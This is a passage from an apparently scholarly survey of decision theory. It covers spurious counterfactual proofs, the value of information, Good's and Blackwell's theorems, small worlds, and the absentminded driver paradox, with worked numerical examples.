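Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove, directly from the universe's code, that if it returns 10, the universe returns 10. Both statements are true because the agent never returns 10. The mistake is to use a logical "if" to work out what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

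One repair is to have the agent search for proofs about what each action leads to, shortest first, and then take the better action. In this simple universe, it finds the obvious proofs first and takes the $10. But if we rewrite the universe to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the obvious proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, and the agent may find a spurious one first.

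Another approach is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, which at least avoids dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so, and so it goes left even if the right-hand path is better.

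The agent could also try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, and over many similar problems the agent can use it to learn what its actions lead to. But an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a random, one-off theft but wouldn't hire someone who steals as a matter of policy, so the applicant would wrongly conclude from her experiments that stealing is a good policy.

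The problem is easy from outside, because we can replace the agent's output with 10, run the universe and get 10. Soares and Fallenstein describe a general version of this method, which cuts the action off from its causes and sets it by hand. The method works here because we already know where the agent's choice enters the universe, but in a machine made of transistors someone would first have to find "the action". Demski and Garrabrant's agent has the right two options but no reliable way to work out what each would lead to.

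### Adding, removing and merging options

Ann's problem stayed the same with or without duplicate rows and rows that no belief could make optimal. Merging rows, however, can take away control. Professor Procrastinate loses nothing when "accept" replaces "accept and write" and "accept and never write" if he can't settle today whether he will write. For the engineer who can settle it, the merger removes the best option and lowers the best achievable value from 10 to 6.

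Suppose we keep the separate rows and add the merged one. In Jeffrey's theory, the merged row's desirability is an average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best of them. Adding it is harmless if the agent can choose each part. But "staying at home" on a Sunday merges deciding to stay at home with oversleeping, which nobody can choose to do. The merged row was worth 7, more than the 6 for going to church, but the only part the man could choose was worth −20.

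Whether two rows of a decision table are duplicates depends on what the agent takes them to mean. Suppose one row describes surgery as leaving 68 survivors out of 100 patients, and another describes it as causing 32 deaths. We can merge the rows if the doctor choosing knows they are equivalent, but merging them would misrepresent the choice of someone who hasn't noticed this.

Adding a row can also change the outcomes in the others, as mountaineering did for Maurice by making it cowardly to stay at home.

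Finally, an option can disappear without the agent noticing. In another of Koon's examples, a guardian angel would stop the man with the savings from jumping into the woodchipper but would let him invest or gamble, so he can still achieve everything he could before. An imp who blocks investing takes away his best option, although his table still lists all three options. The imp changes nothing if we want to predict what he will try to do, but it gives him a different decision problem if we want to know the best he can do.

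## How do states and information enter?

Ann can list the right options and still have the wrong columns in her table. The columns describe what might happen, and they limit how we can describe what she learns before she chooses.

### Partitions and signals

The simplest model of information is a *partition*. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* defines a partition as a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. Making an observation means learning which one is true. Suppose Ann distinguishes four states, which are rain with wind, rain without wind, dry with wind, and dry without wind. A perfect rain forecast divides these into two rainy states and two dry ones, and Ann learns which pair contains the true state. A perfect wind forecast divides them into windy and windless pairs instead. If she hears both forecasts, she learns which of the four states is true.

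Ann, who hears both forecasts, knows more than someone who hears only one. But we can't say in general whether a person with the rain forecast knows more than a person with the wind forecast, because neither forecast groups the states more finely than the other. Information theory measures both forecasts in bits. If wind and calm are equally likely, the wind forecast provides 1 bit and the rain forecast only 0.88. *Information in Games and Decision-Making* (2007) notes that this seems to be a different sense of "information" from the one in decision theory. If Ann doesn't care about wind and the wind forecast doesn't help her predict rain, it is worthless to her even though it provides more bits.

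Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, so they don't divide the weather into neat groups. A *signal* is a message whose probability depends on the state. Lehrer and Shmaya (2008), in *Two Remarks on Blackwell's Theorem*, represent a source of signals as a matrix in which every row adds up to 1. A forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in either weather looks like this:

| | "Rain" | "Dry" |
|---|---|---|
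| It rains | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It stays dry | 0.2 | 0.8 |

We can turn this back into a partition by making the message part of the state. There are then four states, such as "it rains and the forecast was dry", and hearing the forecast rules out two of them.

### What a forecast is worth

Without a forecast, Ann takes her umbrella and expects 7.7. With a perfect one, she takes it on rainy days for a utility of 7 and leaves it at home on dry days for a utility of 10:

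0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.1

No information about rain can be worth more to her than the difference, 1.4.

For the 80 per cent forecast, we first need the probability of each message and the chance of rain after it:

P("rain") = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

P(rain | "rain") = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632

P("dry") = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

P(rain | "dry") = 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097

Ann should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 2/9, so she takes it after "rain" and leaves it after "dry":

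EU(take | "rain") = 0.632 × 7 + 0.368 × 8 = 7.37

EU(leave | "dry") = 0.097 × 0 + 0.903 × 10 = 9.03

Before she hears the forecast, she therefore expects 0.38 × 7.37 + 0.62 × 9.03 = 8.4. The forecast adds 0.7, half as much as a perfect forecast would.

A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the chance of rain after "dry" is then exactly 2/9, and she may as well take the umbrella whatever she hears. Above 60 per cent, each extra ten percentage points of accuracy adds 0.35 to the forecast's value.

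### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both Good and Savage with the result and extends it to evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

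We can see why the theorem holds by splitting each of Ann's expected utilities between the two messages. Each entry below is the probability of the message times the expected utility, given that message, of the action that follows.

| | "Rain" | "Dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

If she chooses without listening, she has to pick one row and gets its total. If she listens, she can pick the larger entry in each column, which gives her 2.8 + 5.6 = 8.4. Picking the largest entry column by column can never give less than the best single row. In symbols, where e is a message and a is an action:

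sum over e of P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)]

The theorem is about what she can expect beforehand. There is still a 6 per cent chance that the forecast is "dry", she leaves her umbrella at home, and it rains.

Good also assumes that listening does not itself lower Ann's payoffs or affect the states, which rules out cases where someone has predicted whether she would listen and arranged the payoffs accordingly. Ann must be sure that she will update by conditional probability, without forgetting anything, and then maximise expected utility. The propositions she could learn must form a partition, and learning one of them must not change how much she values the outcomes.

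Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an everyday case in which the last assumption seems to fail. Someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could first look up who the novel's villain is. The novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the villain and 3 if she does, while the biography is worth 6. If she looks, she will read the biography, so looking lowers her expected utility from 10 to 6. Schwarz traces the problem to the partition too. By looking, she might learn that the butler did it, and she would also learn that she now knows it. If we include that knowledge in each possible answer, the answers no longer cover every possibility, because she might not have looked.

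Ahmed and Salow present a stranger case. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each bet a one-half chance of winning, so she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, buys that bet and loses. She would buy the losing bet wherever the hand pointed, and she can work this out before she looks.

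She can't correct the mistake after looking, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. The possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition. Ahmed and Salow argue that it is far from obvious that people can always tell what their evidence is, and that advice as plain as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on it. The example also works only if she treats the three positions as about equally likely. If she gave the middle one a probability of 0.8, she would buy the winning bet, and looking would be a good idea.

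Ahmed and Salow conclude that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and should look only when looking creates that dependence. A device that bought the odd bet whenever the hand was at an odd number would be worth having, even though looking at the clock is not worthwhile.

The theorem also assumes that Ann has a definite probability for rain. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.5.

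### Comparing two sources

Good's theorem compares a source of information with no information. The mathematician David Blackwell asked when one source is at least as good as another in *every* decision problem. Lehrer and Shmaya restate his answer from 1953. Source S is at least as good as source T in every problem if and only if we can produce T by *garbling* S, which means replacing each message from S with a random message whose probabilities depend only on the one it replaces. If σ and τ are the matrices for S and T, there must be a matrix ε of garbling probabilities such that

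τ = σε

For example, suppose a friend passes on the 80 per cent forecast but reverses it one time in four, whatever the weather. The friend's version is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 and is worth about 7.9 to Ann, compared with 8.4 for the original. The original can't be worse in any problem, because anyone who has it can garble it herself. The converse, which is the surprising half of the theorem, is that if no garbling of S produces T, then T is better than S in some problem.

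For many pairs of sources, which one is better depends on the decision. The weather service that announces "sunny", "cloudy" or "rainy" is worth about 8.37 to Ann, slightly less than the 80 per cent forecast. But suppose she is offered a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 2 if it stays dry. She should accept only if the chance of rain is above 2/3. The 80 per cent forecast never raises it above 0.632, so it is useless for this bet. A "rainy" announcement from the weather service raises it to 0.72, which makes the bet worth 0.72 × 1 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.16. Each source is better for one of the two decisions, so neither is a garbling of the other.

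Blackwell's comparison doesn't depend on the prior. Lehrer and Shmaya point out that we can replace any prior with equal probabilities if we adjust the utilities to compensate. Making this adjustment to Ann's problem gives Beth's, in which rain and dry weather are equally likely but less is at stake in the rain. The 80 per cent forecast raises Beth's expected utility from 5.5 to 6.0, and both figures are Ann's divided by 1.4. Lehrer and Shmaya also prove that the criterion stays the same if an adversary chooses the state to hurt the agent.

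### From information back to the problem

Whitmeyer asks what an agent's ranking of information sources reveals about her decision problem. His observer knows the states, the prior, and that the agent maximises expected utility, but doesn't know her utilities. He proves that a finite number of comparisons can identify her undominated actions, up to relabelling and duplication, and the beliefs at which each is best.

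Three comparisons are enough for Ann:

1. She is indifferent between no information and a siren that never sounds before dry weather and sounds before rain one time in three. The chance of rain is 1 if the siren sounds and 2/9 if it doesn't. Her indifference means that one action is best for her at every probability from 2/9 to 1.
2. Two other sources sometimes announce rain for certain, and do so equally often. Otherwise, one leaves the chance of rain at 1/9, while the other tells her whether it is 0 or 2/9. She is indifferent between them, so one action is best at every probability from 0 to 2/9.
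3. She prefers the 80 per cent forecast to no information. If the same action were best in both ranges, the forecast would be useless to her, so there must be two actions.

The observer now knows how Ann will act after any message, except for the names of her actions. However, we already knew about the 2/9 when we chose these comparisons. Whitmeyer proves that a suitable list of comparisons exists for every problem of this kind, but does not give a method for finding one.

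The observer cannot learn the scale of Ann's utilities from her rankings of information sources, since someone with ten times as much at stake would rank every source the same way. If Ann also reports that a perfect forecast is worth 1.4 more than no forecast, the observer can work out that taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by 7 if it rains and worse by 2 if it stays dry. The observer still cannot detect any bonus that depends only on the weather.

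Whitmeyer remarks that once we know which beliefs favour which action, only one degree of freedom is left in how an agent values information, apart from such bonuses. This is true when Ann has two options but not when she has three. If she can also take the raincoat, worth 6 in rain and 9 in dry weather, she should leave both at home when the chance of rain is below 1/7, wear the raincoat between 1/7 and 1/2, and take the umbrella above 1/2. Cara has the same utilities as Ann, except that the umbrella is worth 11 to her in rain and 4 in dry weather. Her thresholds are also 1/7 and 1/2, so she and Ann will act the same way after any forecast.

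The two women can now choose between two sources of information. A bell rings before half of all dry days and never before rain, while a siren sounds before half of all rainy days and never before dry weather. Both women wear the raincoat if they hear nothing.

| | Gain from the bell | Gain from the siren |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.35 × (10 − 9) = 0.35 | 0.15 × (7 − 6) = 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.35 × (10 − 9) = 0.35 | 0.15 × (11 − 6) = 0.75 |

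Ann prefers the bell and Cara prefers the siren. Their decision problems are the same if we only want to predict what they will do with a message, but not if we also want to predict which source they would pay for. Whitmeyer's full theorem accounts for this by using a utility difference for each pair of neighbouring ranges of belief.

Ann and Beth look identical to an observer who doesn't know their priors. Ann takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is above 2/9, and Beth takes hers when it is above 2/5. But their different priors offset this difference, so both leave the umbrella at home when the message they receive is less than two-thirds as likely before rain as before dry weather.

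### Three cities or two places

All these comparisons start from a set of states that someone has already chosen. *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* discusses an example from a textbook by Peterson in which the choice of states seems to change the advice. A photographer hears that Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York, and knows nothing about how likely each city is.

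| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in America | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Peterson uses two principles that sound harmless: treat states as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown, and merge states that have the same outcomes under every option. The advice depends on which one we apply first. If we start by giving each city probability 1/3, staying is better, worth $6,667 against $5,667 for flying. If we start by merging the last two columns, which are identical, into "America", then Paris and America each get probability 1/2 and flying is better, worth $5,500 against $5,000 for staying.

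Several people in the discussion reply that a problem without a prior is incomplete. One suggests testing whether a problem is complete by checking that we can write it as a function that takes a strategy and some random numbers and returns a score. The photographer's story fails this test until someone supplies probabilities, and a probability of 1/3 for Paris makes a different problem from a probability of 1/2. The person who started the discussion answers that there are still several reasonable ways to complete the story.

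The reply explains why the two tables can disagree without decision theory being inconsistent, but it doesn't settle which table applies to the photographer. She may not need an exact probability, though, because staying is better if the probability of Paris is below 4/9. So she can ask whether anything she knows about film stars makes Paris that likely. (A comment in the discussion gives 4/11 instead of 4/9, because of an algebra error.)

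If each city has probability 1/3, merging Los Angeles and New York into one column with probability 2/3 does no harm if she has to choose now, but it can if she may learn something first. Suppose a friend in New York offers to tell her whether Roberts is there. If the friend says no, Paris and Los Angeles are equally likely and she should fly. The offer raises her expected payoff from $6,667 to $7,000. With only a column for "America", she can't work out the new probabilities after a "no" unless she remembers that half of that column's probability belonged to New York.

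### Small worlds

Savage called a simplified set of states a *small world*. He said we make one by neglecting some distinctions between states, "not by ignoring some states outright" (quoted in Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004, *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"*). For example, we can treat Los Angeles and New York as one place, but we can't leave out Paris.

The outcomes in a small world can depend on uncertain facts that the model leaves out. Ann gives a soaking a utility of 0, but suppose this is the average of 5 on a mild day and −5 on a cold one, which are equally likely. A thermometer doesn't help her predict rain, so it has no value according to her two-column table. But on a mild day, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, compared with 7.7 for taking it. On a cold day she should take it. The thermometer therefore raises her expected utility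 from 7.7 to 8.1. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992), Savage's axioms don't by themselves imply that maximising expected utility within a small world is optimal.

A world can also be "small" in the sense that an agent can think it through in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* illustrates this with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, whereas in a large one you can cross some bridges only when you come to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds because its probabilities result from a long process of revision. An agent starts with gut feelings, asks what she would believe after each possible piece of news, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. She can finish only if she can list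 all the news she might receive.

Binmore thinks an agent in a large world may reasonably break the rule for conditional probability. Suppose she considers E more likely than F and then learns B, which is true if either E or F is. The rule requires her to still consider E more likely. But if she had never thought carefully about B, because it seemed too unlikely to be worth the effort, learning it gives her a reason to think again, and she may decide that F is more likely. Binmore's example of such a surprise is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Good's theorem doesn't apply to an agent who expects to revise her beliefs like this, since it assumes that she will update by conditional probability.

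Even in a small world, the choice of states can determine whether someone's choices look irrational. Schipper shows this with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each green or blue, in unknown proportions. People choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D. The last column is Schipper's addition.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
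| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The usual view is that people could plausibly choose A and D because they know the chances of winning those bets. With only the first three columns, no expected utility maximiser could prefer both, since preferring A to B requires red to be more likely than green, and preferring D to C requires the opposite. But someone who doesn't quite trust the experimenter might act as if there were 30 balls of each colour and one brown ball. A is then worth about $34 and B about $33, while D is worth about $67 and C about $66. The example shows that an observer who calls this person's choices inconsistent is assuming that they both use the same three states. It doesn't show that people really have this doubt, and a different doubt, in which an odd ball paid out on B and C, would be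 just as reasonable and would cancel the first.

Gyntelberg and Hansen keep the usual rules of probability within each small world but allow an agent to have several small worlds that don't fit together into one large set of states. They use the gaps between these small worlds to explain Ellsberg's puzzle.

### Becoming aware of new states

Ann may also discover that her table was missing something. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, distinguishes two ways this can happen, using the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner has never thought of a tsunami, his states aren't exhaustive. If he has thought of one but doesn't distinguish whether it comes from the east or the west, his states are too coarse. Outcomes can also be non-exhaustive or too coarse.

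Dietrich gives axioms under which an agent maximises expected utility at every level of awareness and revises her probabilities and utilities by fixed rules as her awareness changes. When new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old events keep their ratios, and the utilities of the old outcomes change only by a positive linear transformation. Suppose Ann realises that it might hail and gives hail a probability of 0.1. Rain goes from 0.3 to 0.27 and dry weather from 0.7 to 0.63, so their ratio is still 3 to 7. An earlier model by Karni and Vierø has a similar rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. Ann's revision reverses ordinary updating, which removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If she then learned that it wouldn't hail, her probabilities for rain and dry weather would return to 0.3 and 0.7.

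In Ahn and Ergin's model, probabilities can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. The model can describe a photographer who gives Paris a probability of 1/3 when she thinks of the possibilities as three cities, and 1/2 when she thinks of them as Paris and America. It doesn't determine which probability she should use.

The rule about ratios also doesn't determine how likely Ann should think hail is, and her decision may depend on that probability. Suppose hail would wreck an expensive umbrella, so that taking it is worth −10 in hail and leaving it at home is worth 0. She should still take the umbrella if she thinks the chance of hail is 1 per cent, but leave it at home if she thinks the chance is above about 6.5 per cent.

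## What if the agent cannot tell one decision point from another?

A forecast is useful to Ann only if she still remembers it when she decides whether to take her umbrella. If she has forgotten it, she has to make the same choice whatever it said. Some agents can't even tell whether they have already made the choice they now face. This is hard to represent in a table with one choice and one set of states, so game theorists use a tree that shows the choices in order.

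### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

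Piccione and Rubinstein define a finite decision problem by five things, written (H, u, C, ρ, I):

- H is a finite set of *histories*, which are sequences of actions by the agent or by chance. If a history is in H, so is every earlier stage of it. The driver has five: the empty history at the start, (exit), (continue), (continue, exit) and (continue, continue).
- u gives a utility to each history after which nobody moves. For the driver, (exit) has 0, (continue, exit) has 4 and (continue, continue) has 1.
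- C is the set of histories after which chance moves. The driver's problem has none.
- ρ gives the agent's probabilities for what chance will do after each history in C.
- I divides the remaining histories, after which the agent moves, into *information sets*. The agent can't distinguish the histories in one set, so the same actions must be available after each of them. The driver has a single information set, which contains the empty history and (continue).

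A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each information set. So no policy is certain to get the driver home, because getting there requires him to continue at one intersection and exit at the other.

The agent's *experience* at a history is the sequence of information sets she has been in and actions she has taken, ending with her current information set. She has *perfect recall* if any two histories in the same information set give her the same experience. Suppose Ann hears the forecast, chooses her breakfast, and can't remember the forecast when she gets to the door. Her information set at the door then contains histories with different experiences, so she has imperfect recall. But she still knows that she is at the door and no longer at breakfast. The driver doesn't know even which of his decision points he has reached, because one history in his information set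 is an earlier stage of the other. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*.

This can happen even to an agent with a good memory. A driver could picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. Some researchers exclude such cases by assumption. For example, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have come before, which rules out absentmindedness but allows other kinds of forgetting.

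### Planning in the bar

If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every intersection and sleep at the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he instead tosses a coin at each intersection and exits on heads, he has a one-half chance of ending up in the disastrous area, a one-quarter chance of getting home and a one-quarter chance of reaching the motel, for an average payoff of 1.25. Tossing the coin once in the bar and following that result at both intersections would give an average payoff of only 0.5.

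If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected utility is

EU(p) = p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed choice of actions only when the agent is absentminded.

Finding the best plan is easy here but can be very hard in larger problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that these problems are equivalent to maximising a polynomial, like 4p − 3p², over the probabilities the agent can assign at each information set. Even with one player they are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently, and Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that this holds even without absentmindedness. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*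 (2024), it can also be hard to work out how much a better memory would raise the agent's payoff. For the driver this is easy, because with perfect recall he would get home every time and receive 4, which is 8/3 more than the 4/3 he can expect from his best plan now.

### Thinking again at the intersection

Suppose the driver follows the best plan and reaches an intersection. In 300 journeys with this plan, he would reach the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore find it natural for him to believe that he is at the first with probability 300/500 = 0.6.

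He now reconsiders the whole policy. If he is at the first intersection, continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. His expected utility is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

By this formula, the old plan of p = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but the best value of p is now 1/3, which is worth 1.8. He therefore wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he was certain all along that he would reach an intersection. Yet if he had chosen p = 1/3 in the bar, his expected payoff would have been only 1.

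The new policy is also inconsistent with the belief that led to it. A driver who continues only a third of the time is at the first intersection with probability 3/4, and with that belief the best p is 1/2. Only p = 4/9 is the best policy given the belief it implies. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a policy *time consistent*, but its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is only about 1.19, less than the 1.33 of the best plan.

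If the driver cannot flip a coin to decide, neither choice is stable. If he plans to continue, he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting is worth 2 on average, more than continuing, and he should exit. But if he plans to exit, he must be at the first intersection, so he should continue.

### How much does he control?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. At each intersection, the driver can decide only what to do there. His choice at the other intersection is in the past or the future, and he should treat it as fixed when he decides what to do now.

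Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second:

EU(exit) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues from the first, he has a one-third chance of exiting at the second and getting home, and otherwise ends up at the motel. That is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1:

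EU(continue) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The earlier calculation gave 1/3 because it assumed he would change his behaviour at both intersections.

Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the same calculation. They call it the *modified multiself* approach because it treats the driver as several selves, each of whom takes the others' behaviour as given. They prove that the best plan always passes this test. But a policy can pass it without being the best plan. Suppose someone must choose left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second, and gets 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 otherwise. If she expects to choose left on the other occasion, she should choose left now, even though two rights would be better.

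The driver's indifference also depends on giving the first intersection a probability of 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another reasonable rule, which divides the probability of each journey equally among its intersections. The driver exits at the first intersection on one-third of his journeys and passes through both on the rest, so this rule gives the first intersection a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he should depart from the plan in the opposite direction, by continuing.

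There is a betting argument against the rule. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a driver will pass one intersection or two. The rule gives the one-intersection road a probability of 1/2, so at each intersection he would accept a bet that wins $1.10 on that road and loses $1 on the other. But he loses twice on the longer road, so he loses an average of 45 cents per journey. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is right.

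A further assumption is that the driver's information sets don't overlap. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test.

### Why the journey seems worth more on the road

The plan was worth 1.33 in the bar but is worth 1.6 at an intersection. A driver who believed both figures would be willing to sell the journey's payoff for 1.33 before he left, but would refuse that price a few minutes later. A second paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, *The Forgetful Passenger*, helps to explain the difference. A passenger's car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the journey, the chance of winning is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, the passenger thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3, so the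 chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and a ticket gains about $3.33 on average. If he buys one at every intersection he reaches, he makes an average of $5 per journey, because he holds two tickets whenever he wins.

Over 300 journeys, the driver's figure of 1.33 is the average payoff per journey, and his figure of 1.6 is the average payoff per intersection visited, which counts the longer journeys twice. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly concludes that the driver's evaluation of his plan does change on the road, but that he only seems to be in danger of reneging on it.

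Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend a different answer. They distinguish possibilities by the driver's final destination and the present time, and have him update when he sees an exit. He then maximises

(8p − 6p²) / (p + 1)

which gives p ≈ 0.53. They argue that no other policy protects him from a series of bets on which he is sure to lose. But the formula is the average payoff per intersection visited, and p = 0.53 is worth only about 1.28 per journey. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* had derived the same formula and argued that it is right for bets offered at each intersection, but wrong for choosing a policy, since it counts some journeys twice and each journey pays only once. This objection seems right if the driver cares only about where he spends the night.

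### Piccione and Rubinstein's answer

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the driver should follow the plan he made in the bar. In a response to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they object only to the claim that he must treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed. They ask why he should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

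They also describe a case in which the driver does control his later choice. At each intersection, a computer program calculates the rational policy. The driver then types Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that uses a different probability of continuing from then on. Suppose the original program's probability of continuing is 2/3 and the replacement's is 1/3. If the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing N has an expected payoff of 1.8 and typing Y has one of 1.6. Aumann and colleagues' reply doesn't apply here, because typing N now also sets the probability of continuing at the next intersection.

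The case for typing N is unstable for the same reason as in the version without a coin. If the driver would always type N, he would do so at the first intersection, and the program would never ask him again. He could then infer from being asked that he is at the first intersection, where N is worth 1 and Y is worth at least 1.33. So typing N looks best only to a driver who thinks he usually types Y.

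### One tree, several problems

Isbell instead interpreted the decision-maker in such trees as an organisation whose agents have the same interests but act on different occasions. Either head office has to give them simple instructions or the agents can't communicate. Suppose head office sends the same instruction to two agents, one at each intersection. Neither agent can change the other's instruction, so Aumann and colleagues' assumption is correct for this organisation. But a person driving alone might be able to make a resolution at the first intersection and keep it at the second, even if he has forgotten making it.

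The economist Itzhak Gilboa goes further and treats the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may act first. But these agents have an equilibrium that the driver doesn't, in which one always exits and the other always continues. If the agent who continues acts first, they get home. Otherwise they end up in the disastrous area. The average payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve because he can't act as one agent at the first intersection and the other at the second.

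Piccione and Rubinstein's main point is that an information set can be a place where the agent *decides* or a place where he *carries out* an earlier decision. Their five-part definition doesn't specify which. With perfect recall the difference doesn't matter, because the best plan is still best at every later stage. With imperfect recall, the same tree can stand for several problems:

| What the driver can settle at an intersection | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff per journey |
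|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because he settled it in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Only his present choice | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| A policy for this intersection and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Nothing, and he can't randomise | 1 | 1 |
| One agent's choice, where the other agent may act differently | 1 for one agent, 0 for the other | 2 |

In the top row, the driver keeps to the policy that was best by his prior, so this is a case of updateless choice. His two choices also match, though no one predicts or copies him. The page *absent minded driver dilemma* on the forum LessWrong points out that only his poor memory connects them.

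The distinction matters for ordinary forgetting too. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer who can see the battlefield and another who controls the artillery but can't see it. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to be in the north or the south. The observer can withdraw, which is worth 2, or call for fire. A hit is worth 3 in the north and 4 in the south, and a miss is worth 0. If the gun's direction has to be the same in both cases, the best plan is to aim south and to withdraw if the enemy is in the north, which is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. But an observer who sees the enemy in the north would rather change the plan to "call for fire and aim north". If his radio can carry that order, even though he can't describe what he sees, the two officers can get 3.5 on average. Which decision problem they face therefore depends on what the radio can carry.

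In Savage's theory, states don't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver reaches the second intersection depends on what he does at the first. Milano and Perea avoid this by defining the states as the exits he will fail to notice. He drives straight past any exit he misses. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will miss only the first exit and a 10 per cent chance that he will miss both. Planning to leave at the first exit he notices is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, while continuing is worth 1. When he sees an exit, he learns that he hasn't missed both, and leaving is now worth 0.3 × 4 / 0.9 = 1.33. Leaving is the better choice both when he plans and when he sees an exit, but his problem is different from that of the original driver, who notices every intersection and forgets it afterwards.

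Some changes to a tree preserve the problem. Gimbert and colleagues show that reordering the actions can turn certain trees into equivalent ones that have a milder kind of forgetting and that a computer can solve efficiently.

### What people do

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan tested whether people depart from their plans. They showed 144 students in Jena a series of road maps with various payoffs. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, the computer used the same urn for both intersections. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the student filled a separate urn each time.

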